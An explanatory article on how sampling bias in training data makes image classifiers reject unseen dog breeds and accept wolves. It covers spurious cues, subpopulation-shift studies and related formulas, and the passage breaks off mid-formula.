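# Sampling bias in training data: why a dog classifier can reject some dogs and accept wolves

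## What sampling bias is and the two errors it causes

Sampling bias occurs when a method of collecting examples makes some members of a population more likely to be included than others and nobody corrects the imbalance. It can cause errors in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, because the classifier learns its rule for each category from the examples people supply. Suppose a dog classifier is trained on photographs of popular dog breeds and other animals, but no wolves. It may reject a dog whose breed was left out, and it may accept a wolf because no example taught it to exclude wolves. "Bias" does not imply wrongdoing here, since most biased samples arise because people collect the examples that are easiest to get.

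### How examples become a classifier

The target class is the category a classifier is built to recognise, in this case "dog". An engineer gathers photographs and labels each one "dog" or "not dog"; those labelled "not dog" are called counterexamples. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. It turns the pixels of a photograph into a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off, say 0.5, turns the score into a yes or a no. At the start of training, the scores are more or less arbitrary. A second formula, the loss, measures how far each score is from the photograph's label. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, until further adjustments barely reduce it.

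The loss is an average over the training examples only. If no training photograph contains a wolf, two settings of the parameters can give identical scores on every training photograph but disagree about every wolf. Both settings then have the same loss, so the data provide no basis for choosing the better one.

### Population, frame and sample

The engineer cares about performance on the population of use, meaning all the inputs the classifier will receive once deployed. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) distinguish this population from the one on which engineers develop and test a model, and point out that the two may not be alike. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* by Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), a set of guidelines by engineers from rail, aerospace and automotive companies, defines the population just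 as broadly, as every observation possible in the conditions where the system will operate.

An engineer cannot photograph every animal that a classifier will be used on, so she relies on what survey statisticians call a sampling frame, the source of her examples. Statistics Canada, in *Coverage and frames*, defines a frame as "any list, material or device" that gives access to the units under study, and calls it undercoverage when a frame lacks units it should contain. For a dog classifier, the frame might be a website where owners post pictures of their pets. The sample is the set of photographs that the engineer takes from it. If the website has no pictures of wolves, the sample will have none either, however carefully she chooses.

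A collection drawn from another can also lack what the first one lacked. *Meta-Album* (2023) records that Stanford Dogs, a public collection for telling breeds apart, took its images and labels from ImageNet, a much larger general collection. Stanford Dogs has more than 20,000 images of 120 breeds, but it has no Dogo Argentino, a large white hunting dog, because ImageNet had none, according to *Identifying Individual Dogs in Social Media Images* (2020). How many other kinds of dog are missing depends on how one counts them, but *Multi-Attention Multi-Class Constraint for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2018) introduced a collection with 362 categories of dog.

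Gaps like these seldom come from a decision to exclude anything. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) lists habits that skew a collection, including a preference for data that is easy to get and for examples with a single undisputed label. An engineer who cleans a dataset by discarding every photograph that one person labelled "dog" and another "wolf" removes the animals nearest the boundary between dogs and wolves, which the classifier most needs.

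*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) states the idea formally. Let Q be the distribution of cases in the population of use, and let S equal 1 if a case enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The training distribution P is then Q restricted to cases with S = 1. If the chance of entering differs between groups, P differs from Q. When a group is scarce in the sample, an engineer can often compensate by multiplying its loss by its share in Q divided by its share in P. When a group is absent, as in a collection without wolves, its share in P is zero, so the ratio is undefined and no weighting helps. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming common support, which requires that whatever can occur in the population can also occur in the sample.

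Usage varies. Google calls the whole family of such biases "selection bias" in its teaching material for developers, and keeps "sampling bias" for data collected without proper randomisation. An uneven sample is not always faulty. Cappi and colleagues let engineers over-represent difficult situations, such as aircraft landings, in training data, and insist on true proportions only when the aim is to estimate performance in operation. Suresh and Guttag note that a sample that matches the population exactly can still serve a small group badly, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples.

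### Other reasons for mistakes

Random error is the difference that arises by chance between a sample and the frame it is drawn from. If wolves make up 5% of a frame and an engineer picks 20 photographs at random, she has about a 36% chance of getting no wolves. With 100 photographs, the chance is about 0.6%. Random error shrinks as the sample grows, but sampling bias does not. A big biased sample can do more damage than a small fair one because people trust it more.

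The clearest measurement of this comes from opinion research. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys of how many American adults had received a first dose of Covid-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overshot the official figure by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A panel of about 1,000 people, which its organisers had recruited by post from a national list of addresses, was 4.2 points out. Bradley and colleagues write the error of such an estimate as a product:

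error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and being vaccinated, N and n are the sizes of the population and the sample, and σ is the spread of the quantity in the population. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. If ρ stays away from zero, the error becomes small only when n approaches N. By this formula, the Facebook survey in April 2021 was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The formula doesn't apply directly to a classifier, which learns a rule instead of estimating one average, but collecting ten times as many photographs from a website without wolves still adds no wolves to the training data.

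Wrong labels are a separate problem from sampling bias. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, which reduces the problem. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings people gave them, and it gives women lower scores. He also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes because the ratings themselves were skewed. Similarly, if the people labeling animal photographs mistake malamutes for wolves, adding more malamutes with the same wrong label will not help.

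A classifier's errors can also come from the design of the model. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) contrast sampling bias, a property of the data, with inductive bias, the assumptions that a learning method brings to any data. Their example is a straight line, y = Ax + B, fitted to points on the curve y = x². Adding more points does not make the line match the curve. Similarly, if a dog classifier shrank every photograph to a few dozen pixels, huskies and wolves would look nearly the same, and even a sample full of wolves would not help it tell them apart.

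### A thousand photographs

A false rejection occurs when a classifier rejects a member of the target class, such as a dog that it labels "not dog". A false acceptance occurs when it accepts a non-member, such as a wolf that it labels "dog". In medicine and statistics, these errors are called false negatives and false positives, respectively. Both also occur in classifiers of faces and medical scans, where they affect people.

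The following figures are invented. An engineer trains a dog classifier on a sample with plenty of common dog breeds and other animals, but no rare breeds or wolves. Once in use, the classifier labels 1,000 photographs.

| Group | In the training sample? | Photographs | Accepted as dog | Rejected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs of common breeds | Yes | 700 | 686 (98%) | 14 | 686 |
| Dogs of rare breeds | No | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 | 60 |
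| Wolves | No | 50 | 35 (70%) | 15 | 15 |
| Other animals | Yes | 150 | 3 (2%) | 147 | 147 |
| All | | 1,000 | 784 | 216 | 908 |

In use, the classifier is right on 908 of 1,000 photographs, or 90.8%, but its errors are very unevenly spread. Of the 92 errors, 75 fall among the 150 photographs of rare-breed dogs and wolves, where it is right exactly half the time. It rejects 40% of the rare-breed dogs and accepts 70% of the wolves. Among common breeds and other animals, it errs on 2% of photographs.

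### Why the held-out test gave no warning

Before release, the engineer had taken the standard precaution of keeping part of her collection out of training and measuring accuracy on this held-out test set. This is a good check against memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training photographs would do badly on new ones. But her test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so they too were all common breeds and other animals. With those two groups in the proportions of the table, the classifier gets 833 of 850 right, or 98.0%.

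Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the photographs. The test set contains no rare breeds or wolves, so accuracy on them does not affect the score. A classifier would score 98.0% on this test whether it got all rare breeds and wolves right or all of them wrong, but its accuracy in use would be 98.3% in the first case and 83.3% in the second.

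A larger test set from the same source would only make the engineer more confident. Cappi and colleagues give a formula for how far the true error rate p may exceed the error rate p̂ that an engineer observes on n test examples. With confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n

With 17 errors in 850 photographs, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.9% at 95% confidence. A hundred times as many photographs with the same error rate would lower the bound to 2.1%, but the error rate in use is 9.2%. The formula is correct, but Cappi and colleagues state that it requires test examples drawn independently from the target distribution, and these were drawn from the sampling frame.

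The same thing happens with real collections. *Dog Identification using Soft Biometrics and Neural Networks* (2020) describes a split of Stanford Dogs, with 12,000 images for training and 8,580 for testing, that leaves the Dogo Argentino out of both parts. Even a strict test can have this problem, as Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, using photographs of rubbish from northern Bangladesh. Most researchers in that field split their photographs at random, so pictures of the same bottle end up in both the training and test sets. Jahan and colleagues kept whole objects out of training, and their best model still scored 98.8% on a measure that averages over the 23 classes. On a collection from Dhaka, the accuracy of models of the same kind fell by 15 to 22 points. Although no object appeared in both the training and test sets,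 the original test included no photographs from Dhaka.

Lee and Benes (2026), in *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, trained a model to identify tree species from laser scans in 25 separate collections. Under the usual random split, it identified the species of 5,566 trees with 95% accuracy. They then retrained it so that each of these trees was scored by a model trained without any examples of its species from its own group of collections. Accuracy on the same trees fell to 60%, and for silver birch it fell from 91% to 25%. Further training runs with matched numbers of examples indicated that the smaller training set alone did not explain the drop. Every species still appeared in training through other collections, so this is a milder case than a dog breed missing from every source.

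One problem is that data has features specific to its source, and a classifier can come to rely on them. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained a classifier to detect childhood pneumonia from properties of the X-ray image files, such as dimensions and file size, without using any pixels. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on sick and on healthy children) was 99.2% within the training collection and 49.6%, no better than guessing, on a separate test set. Scenery can also be such a feature, as snow was in a well-known experiment with huskies and wolves. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a wildlife classifier whose accuracy fell from 95.6% at the camera locations in its training data to 68.7% at new ones.

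The two errors in the invented example come from different gaps in the sample. Fixing the false rejections requires adding photographs of rare breeds labelled "dog", and fixing the false acceptances requires adding photographs of wolves labelled "not dog". Moving the cut-off cannot replace either addition, because a stricter cut-off that rejects more wolves will also tend to reject more rare-breed dogs, and a looser one will tend to accept more of both.

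## Why unseen breeds are rejected and unseen wolves accepted

The loss is computed only on the animals in the sample, so it does not determine how a classifier scores an unseen breed or a wolf. Those scores depend on how the trained formula generalizes to animals outside the sample.

### How a rule extends beyond its examples

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. With θ standing for the model's parameters, the average loss that it reduces over n photographs is:

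L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label (1 for "dog", 0 for "not dog"), f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's score, and ℓ is the loss on that one photograph. Under the usual loss, a photograph's influence on each adjustment grows with the gap between its score and its label. A dog that scores 0.60 has forty times the influence of one that scores 0.99, other things being equal, and a breed with no photographs in the training data has none.

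*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how, once an easy feature separates most of the examples, the loss on those examples flattens out and little is left to make the model learn other features. If a long muzzle is enough to tell the dogs in a sample from the cats, training may teach the model little else about dogs.

An example with made-up numbers shows how one rule can cause both errors. The model uses two measurements of each animal, its muzzle (+2 if long, −2 if short) and its ears (+1 if floppy, −1 if erect). The muzzle has the larger numbers because it takes up more of the picture. Every dog in the sample has a long muzzle and floppy ears, and every cat has a short muzzle and erect ears. The model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the two results and converts the total t into a score, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

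Both weights start at zero. Each adjustment changes a weight in proportion to its measurement, so the muzzle weight grows twice as fast as the ear weight. When the dogs in the sample reach a score of 0.99, the weights are about 1.84 and 0.92. The last column of the table shows the scores from a different rule, which uses only the ears, with a weight of 4.6.

| Animal | In the sample? | Muzzle | Ears | Score after training | Score from ears alone |
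|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-muzzled, floppy-eared dog | Yes | +2 | +1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cat | Yes | −2 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pug | No | −2 | +1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Wolf | No | +2 | −1 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Husky | No | +2 | −1 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The trained rule rejects the pug and accepts the wolf. The ears-only rule gets both right but rejects the husky. Both rules have the same loss on the sample, and training arrived at the first only because the muzzle values happened to be larger. This is inductive bias, as in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve. A deep network has millions of parameters instead of two weights, so its tendencies are much harder to predict, but they determine its scores for unseen animals in the same way.

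The husky and the wolf have identical measurements in this example, so no choice of weights could separate them. An engineer who added wolves labelled "not dog" to the training data would also have to add a measurement that differs between the two animals.

### Four types of shift

A sample can differ from the population of use in several ways, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formula that separates them. They treat a photograph x as a combination of core features, x_core, which go with the label everywhere, and attributes, a, which can vary without changing the label. The shape of the skull might be a core feature of dogs, while the coat and the background are attributes. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a label y as a product of three terms:

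P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The core term, on the left, measures how strongly the core features indicate the label. The attribute term compares how common the attributes are among animals with that label and among all animals with the same core features. The class term, P(y), is how common the label is overall. Yang and colleagues assume that the core term is the same in the sample and in use, so the problems come from the other two terms.

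A spurious correlation between an attribute and a label holds in the training sample but not in the images the classifier is used on. One dataset that Yang and colleagues use shows more of its cats indoors and more of its dogs outdoors. Suppose that grass is behind 80% of the dogs in a sample, but behind 40% of all the animals with the same core features. The attribute term for "dog" is then 80/40 = 2, so grass doubles the estimated probability that an animal is a dog. If grass is equally common behind all animals in the images the classifier is used on, the term should be 1.

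Attribute imbalance means that some versions of an attribute are much rarer than others. For example, a sample might have hundreds of short-haired dogs but only a handful of Pulis, whose coats hang in cords. Yang and colleagues expect lower confidence for the rare version. In their formula, however, how rare a coat is among dogs matters only relative to how rare it is among other animals. A wolf-grey coat lowers the probability of "dog" if it is rare among the sample's dogs and common among its other animals. A corded coat that appears only on dogs should raise that probability, if the classifier can learn the connection from so few photographs.

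Class imbalance is a difference in how often each label appears in the sample. With 19 dogs for every wolf, the class term favours "dog" by 19 to 1. If the other terms are equal for an animal, the classifier assigns a 95% probability that it is a dog, even if the classifier will be used in a forest where wolves are just as common as dogs.

The remaining type is attribute generalization, in which the classifier is used on a population containing an attribute value that never occurs with a given label in the sample. The Dogo Argentino, which is missing from Stanford Dogs, is an example. For this breed, P(a | y, x_core) is zero in the sample. If other animals in the sample share the breed's appearance, the attribute term is zero and wrongly rules out "dog". If none do, the term is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A classifier can get the breed right only if training has separated the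 core features of dogs from the attributes that came with them, and the loss on the sample may be low even without this separation.

The training photographs lack some breeds under "dog" and wolves under "not dog", so both errors in the running example are cases of attribute generalization. Better training methods have helped least with this problem. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 collections, and several improved on standard training for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but not for attribute generalization. On Living-17, a collection of animal photographs made to test attribute generalization, accuracy on the worst class was 27.7% with standard training and 33.1% with the best alternative.

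### Dogs of breeds the model never saw

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) introduced Living-17 and a way to test attribute generalization without collecting new photographs. They grouped ImageNet's classes into broader "superclasses", such as "dog" or "bear", and randomly divided the kinds of animal in each superclass into two sets. A model trains on one set and is tested on the other, and the correct answer for every dog in both sets is "dog". *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, from the robustness software library, gives the example of a model that learns dogs from Labradors and golden retrievers and cats from Egyptian and tabby cats, then has to distinguish mastiffs and poodles from Persian and alley cats. Because all the photographs come from one collection, differences between sources have little effect on the result.

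Santurkar and colleagues did part of the grouping by hand. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and WordNet puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". The researchers removed such groupings, since no one could learn what a roof looks like from photographs of umbrellas. They also moved "dog" to the same level as "cat", although the dog branch in WordNet is 25 times as large.

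Living-17 has 17 superclasses, each with two kinds of animal for training and two for testing, and dog and wolf are separate classes. A model trained to recognize dogs from bloodhounds and Pekinese is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. For wolves, the training images show coyotes and red wolves, and the test images show timber wolves and white wolves. Santurkar and colleagues report the accuracy on each class, which counts a papillon labelled "wolf" the same as a papillon labelled "crab", so it does not show how often models confuse dogs with wolves.

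Six standard image network designs were trained on Living-17 and three similar collections. In most cases, accuracy fell by more than 30% when the networks moved from new photographs of familiar kinds to photographs of unseen kinds. Networks that were more accurate on familiar kinds also tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy on unseen kinds.

To check whether the drop occurred because the unseen kinds were hard for anyone to place, Santurkar and colleagues paid people online to do a similar task. Each person saw 20 photographs from each of two unnamed superclasses and assigned 12 more photographs to one or the other. People did only slightly worse on unseen kinds than on familiar ones, and on Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. The best network, given the same two-way choices, did better than people on familiar kinds but worse on unseen ones.

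This comparison slightly favours people over the network. Santurkar and colleagues withheld the names so that people would judge by the photographs alone, but anyone who sees a bloodhound beside a Pekinese will recognise that the group is dogs. People already know many breeds, while a network trained on Living-17 has been shown only two. The human results show that the photographs contain enough information to classify the unseen kinds, but not that a person could learn the category from two breeds.

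Santurkar and colleagues also tested which part of the network was responsible for the failure. A network's earlier layers turn pixels into features, and its last layer weighs those features to produce a score for each class. Retraining only the last layer on photographs of the previously unseen kinds raised accuracy substantially, but not to the level of networks trained on those kinds from the start. So the original network had learned some features useful for recognizing a papillon but weighted them wrongly, and it had never learned others.

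Retraining the last layer requires labelled photographs of the missing breeds, which an engineer with a biased sample does not have. Changes to training that need no such photographs have helped less. When Santurkar's networks were trained on pictures with added random noise, or with small distortions chosen to fool the network, the share of accuracy they kept rose by a few percentage points at most. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) describes networks that learn how the classes relate in a hierarchy. Their accuracy on the unseen kinds in Living-17 was about 1.7 to 3.5% higher than that of comparable networks.

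Newer designs have not removed the problem. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five networks on Living-17, the oldest designed in 2012 and the two newest in the early 2020s. The networks' accuracy was 80–90% on familiar kinds and 43–61% on unseen ones. Their average confidence, the probability they gave to the class they chose, was still 81–87% on the unseen kinds.

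Su and colleagues degraded photographs of familiar kinds, for instance by adding noise, until one of the networks lost as much accuracy on them as it did on unseen kinds. Across four collections, its confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the degraded photographs and 9.9 points on the unseen kinds. A drop in confidence is therefore a weaker warning of error when the breed is unfamiliar than when the photograph is poor.

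### How many breeds are enough

Su and colleagues also used another collection, with 25 classes from ImageNet, that had far more kinds of some animals than of others. The results for six of the classes, all with the same network, are below.

| Class | Kinds in training | Accuracy on those kinds | Accuracy on unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
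| Primate | 12 | 94.7% | 62.0% |
| Cat | 5 | 89.7% | 67.0% |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% |

Random guessing among 25 classes would be right 4% of the time, so the network's "big cat" rule was almost useless for any big cat outside the three kinds it trained on. Its 96.0% accuracy on those three kinds did not reveal this. For dogs, by contrast, the network trained on 117 kinds and wrongly rejected only 4% of the photographs of unseen kinds.

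Some of the advantage of dogs may come from the number of photographs rather than from variety. A class with more kinds generally has more photographs, and in Yang and colleagues' formula a larger class term makes "dog" the more likely answer for any ambiguous animal. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, where they varied the number of kinds per class but kept the number of photographs per class fixed. Average accuracy on unseen kinds rose from 26.1% with one kind per class to 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. So variety helps even without extra photographs, although these figures come from single training runs, and four kinds per class is far fewer than 117.

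Results from a collection of plants, animals and fungi support the same conclusion. Su and colleagues trained the five networks to recognise 25 biological orders from 3,427 species, then tested them on another 3,427 species from the same orders. Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points, compared with 29 to 37 on Living-17. An unseen species in a well-covered order is more likely to have a close relative in the training sample.

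### When the missing breed was in the pretraining data

In their main tests, Santurkar, Su and their colleagues trained networks from random parameters. In practice, engineers often start with a model already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then continue training it on their own photographs (fine-tuning). A breed missing from the fine-tuning data may well have appeared in the pretraining data.

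Living-17 is a poor test of networks pretrained on ImageNet. It consists of ImageNet photographs, so the supposedly unseen breeds were already in the pretraining data. Yang and colleagues trained from scratch on Living-17 but used pretrained networks for their other collections of photographs.

Su and colleagues tested a network pretrained on the 1,000 standard classes of ImageNet. The unseen kinds came from a larger version of ImageNet and were absent from both pretraining and later training. Pretraining on other animals did little for accuracy on these kinds, narrowing the gap between familiar and unseen kinds only from 30.3 points to 28.0. It helped somewhat more by making the network less sure of its answers on unseen kinds, where confidence fell by 14.5 points, compared with 11.2 for the network trained from scratch.

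There is less evidence on breeds that pretraining did include. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst group rose consistently with larger and more varied pretraining collections. Those collections may have helped because they contained the groups in question or because they gave the networks generally better features, and the comparison does not separate the two.

*Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024) includes a test closer to current practice. It takes CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the web, and fine-tunes it on Entity-30, one of Santurkar's collections. In the published version of Entity-30, the class "carnivore" has Italian greyhounds, Bedlington terriers, basenjis and black-footed ferrets in the training set, and otterhounds, Shih-Tzus, Boston bulls and flat-coated retrievers in the test set. CLIP's original training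 data very probably included captioned pictures of all of these. Such a test therefore measures how well fine-tuning preserves what a model has already learned about a breed, not whether the model can recognise a breed it was never trained on.

Santurkar's experiment with the last layer suggests that pretraining could help a classifier accept unseen breeds. A model that has learned from captions that otterhounds are dogs may already have features that place them near other dogs, and the fine-tuned last layer may then accept them even if the fine-tuning data contains no otterhounds. But fine-tuning often adjusts the earlier layers too, with no otterhounds contributing to the loss. Measuring the benefit properly would require pretraining one model with a breed and another without it, then fine-tuning both on identical photographs. None of these studies did this, and the size of the benefit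 is still unknown.

### Why a wolf has to go somewhere

False acceptances have an additional cause in the way classifiers produce answers. Suppose that a model has three classes, "dog", "cat" and "car". It computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(dog) = e^z_dog / (e^z_dog + e^z_cat + e^z_car)

The three probabilities always add up to 1. If a photograph of a wolf gets raw scores of 2.1 for "dog", 0.4 for "cat" and −3 for "car", the probabilities are 84%, 15% and 1%. The model has no "none of these" option, so it labels the wolf "dog" with 84% confidence. The figure means only that the wolf resembles the dogs in the sample more than it resembles the cats and cars.

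Softmax also discards information that might have helped, namely how high the raw scores are overall. If all three were 5 points lower, at −2.9, −4.6 and −8, the probabilities would be the same. An animal that matches every class badly can therefore get the same 84% for "dog" as one that matches "dog" well, if the differences between the scores are equal.

A two-way classifier learns what "not dog" means from its counterexamples. If those were cats and cars, it learned whatever distinguishes dogs from cats and cars, so it can accept a wolf, which has a dog's muzzle, legs and tail. Adding a thousand more photographs of cars would barely change the wolf's score, because the model already classifies cars correctly and they have little influence on further training.

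Generative classifiers also force a choice. They learn a separate model of how the pictures in each class look, P(x | y), and choose the label with the highest value of P(x | y) × P(y). Such a model has to account for the whole picture, so it can't learn only the easiest feature, and Li and colleagues report better accuracy under several kinds of distribution shift. But a wolf still gets the label "dog" if the product is higher for "dog" than for "cat" or "car". To avoid this, the engineer has to add wolves as counterexamples or let the model decline to choose a label.

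### Learning from members only

If the engineer trains the classifier only on photographs of dogs, standard training can reach zero loss with a formula that gives every picture a score of 1. The resulting classifier accepts every dog, wolf, cat and car. Learning a category from its members alone therefore requires a training method that favors narrow rules even without counterexamples.

Children face a similar problem when they learn words, because adults mostly name things for them and seldom list the things a word leaves out. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, proposed a solution that depends on the size of each possible meaning. If someone draws examples at random from a category h with |h| members, each particular member has a chance of 1/|h|. The probability of a set X of n examples is then

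P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as all of them belong to h, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Suppose that a learner sees three Dalmatians, each with the same unfamiliar word, and that "dog" covers ten times as many animals as "Dalmatian". The examples fit both meanings, but they are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as probable if the word means "Dalmatian". It would be a strange coincidence to draw three dogs at random and get a Dalmatian each time.

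Prior beliefs can favor the broader meaning. If the learner initially thought the word was 100 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", the odds would still be 10 to 1 for "dog" after one Dalmatian, equal after two, and 10 to 1 for "Dalmatian" after three. Adults and preschool children made a similar shift in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, extending a new word to other breeds less readily after three Dalmatians than after one.

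The calculation assumes strong sampling, in which someone draws the examples from the category itself. Under weak sampling, someone labels objects that were selected without regard to the category. Every meaning consistent with the labels then makes them equally probable, however many objects it covers, so three Dalmatians don't favor the narrower meaning.

Standard training is closer to weak sampling, because its loss depends on the labels of the photographs and not on how likely the photographs themselves were. If every dog in the sample is a Dalmatian, that coincidence alone does not narrow the learned category. The category narrows only if the counterexamples share features with the missing breeds, or if the learned formula happens to exclude those breeds when applied beyond the training photographs. Generative classifiers have something like the size principle built in. The probabilities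 that such a model assigns to all possible pictures of a dog must add up to 1, so the more kinds of picture it covers, the less probability is left for each.

Sampling bias makes the size principle unreliable. If the three Dalmatians came from the website of a Dalmatian club, the same three photographs would have turned up whether the word meant "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". A learner who assumes they were drawn at random from the category will take the absence of other breeds as evidence about the word's meaning, when it only reflects where the photographs came from. More photographs from the same site make this worse. With ten Dalmatians, the learner would favour the narrow reading by ten billion to one and confidently reject every other breed.

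The variety of the examples also affects infants too young to know any words. In *Evidence for Representations of Perceptually Similar Natural Categories by 3-Month-Old and 4-Month-Old Infants* (1993), Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz showed infants photographs of either cats or dogs. They then showed a new cat and a new dog side by side and measured how long the infants looked at each, since infants tend to look longer at what is unfamiliar. Infants who had seen cats looked longer at the dog, but those who had seen dogs showed no preference for the cat, as if their category of dogs included it.

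Mareschal, French and Quinn (2000) offered an explanation in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*. They measured features of the animals in the photographs, such as leg length and the distance between the ears, and trained a small neural network to reproduce the measurements it was given. They used its error on a new animal to represent the infants' looking time. The network made large errors on dogs after training on cats, but small errors on cats after training on dogs. The dogs in the photographs varied more than the cats, so most of the cats fell within the dogs' range, while many of the dogs fell outside the cats' range.

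If that explanation is right, a different choice of photographs should reverse the result. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) tested this in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization by 3- to 4-Month-Old Infants*, using a varied set of cats and a more uniform set of dogs. The asymmetry reversed both in the network and in the infants, whose category of cats now included dogs.

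This means that training a dog classifier on more varied dogs, without counterexamples, can also make it accept more animals that aren't dogs. The 117 kinds of dog in Su's collection reduced false rejections of unseen kinds to 4%, but the 25 classes did not include wolves. A category broad enough to include both Pekinese and huskies may well include wolves, much as the infants' category of dogs included cats.

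## How a background or colour comes to stand for the animal

A spurious cue is a feature that is associated with a label in the sample but does not define the animal, such as snow behind wolves. The association can arise without anyone planning it. If wildlife photographers work mostly in winter and pet owners take pictures mostly in gardens, a collection of both groups' photos will have snow behind its wolves and grass behind its dogs. Large public collections contain many such pairings. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions that butterflies in ImageNet often appear with flowers, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives zebras in grassland and sharks in water as further examples.

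### The arithmetic of snow

In an invented example, a sample has equal numbers of dogs and wolves. The background is snow for 90% of the wolves and 10% of the dogs, and grass for the rest. Build is less informative than background, with 75% of the dogs and 25% of the wolves measured as "dog-like" and the rest as "wolf-like". Within each species, build and background are unrelated.

Bayes' theorem then allows the odds to be multiplied. For a husky with a dog-like build in snow, the odds of "dog" against "wolf" are:

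1/1 (equal numbers) × 3/1 (build) × 1/9 (snow) = 1/3

The husky's body favours "dog" by 3 to 1, but snow favours "wolf" by 9 to 1, so a model that fits the sample well gives "wolf" a probability of 75%. For a wolf with a wolf-like build on grass, the odds of "dog" are 1/3 × 9/1 = 3/1, so the model gives "dog" a probability of 75%. The same bias in the backgrounds therefore makes the model reject a dog and accept a wolf.

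| Build | Background | Odds, dog to wolf | Probability of "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-like | Grass | 27 to 1 | 96% | Dog |
| Dog-like | Snow | 1 to 3 | 25% | Wolf |
| Wolf-like | Grass | 3 to 1 | 75% | Dog |
| Wolf-like | Snow | 1 to 27 | 4% | Wolf |

In every row, the background determines the answer, and the animal's build changes only the confidence. These probabilities are correct for the sample, where three in four dog-like animals in snow are wolves. A classifier that follows the background classifies about 90% of the sample correctly, while one that uses only the build classifies about 75% correctly. A held-out test set from the same source gives the same two figures, so an engineer who chooses by test accuracy will choose the model that detects snow. If half of each species stands in snow where the models are used, that model's accuracy falls to 50%, while the build-based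 model's stays at 75%.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It could use cues such as the names of frequent posters, and it scored 94.0% on held-out messages but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of those cues scored lower on the held-out messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%.

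A cue does less damage when the other evidence is stronger. If a pug's build favours "dog" by 100 to 1, snow reduces the odds to 100 to 9, which is still a 92% probability of "dog". The husky is misclassified because its build favours "dog" by only 3 to 1. The damage also depends on how strongly snow is associated with wolves. If snow is behind a share s of the wolves and 1 − s of the dogs, it favours "wolf" by s to 1 − s, and the husky's build outweighs it only when s is below 75%.

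Using the background can help a classifier. If the classifier will only ever run in a place where 90% of wolves and 10% of dogs appear in snow, using the snow makes it more accurate. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spawrious* that people also use context to recognise things. They count a spurious feature as harmful when it is enough to produce a label without the object in the picture.

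### Why training takes up the cue

The snow in the example is a better predictor than the build, so lowering the loss favours it. But even when the animal's body would predict the label just as well, training can settle on another cue that is easier to extract from the pixels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, give colour as a case. Telling a bright patch from a dark one takes much less processing than telling a dog's skull from a cat's. They describe networks that quickly learn to classify by the biased feature, early in training. After that, too little loss remains to make the network learn much else, as with the muzzle and ears in the earlier example.

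Kim and colleagues define this sort of biased data with mutual information, written I, which is the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(b(X_train); Y) ≫ I(b(X_test); Y) ≈ 0

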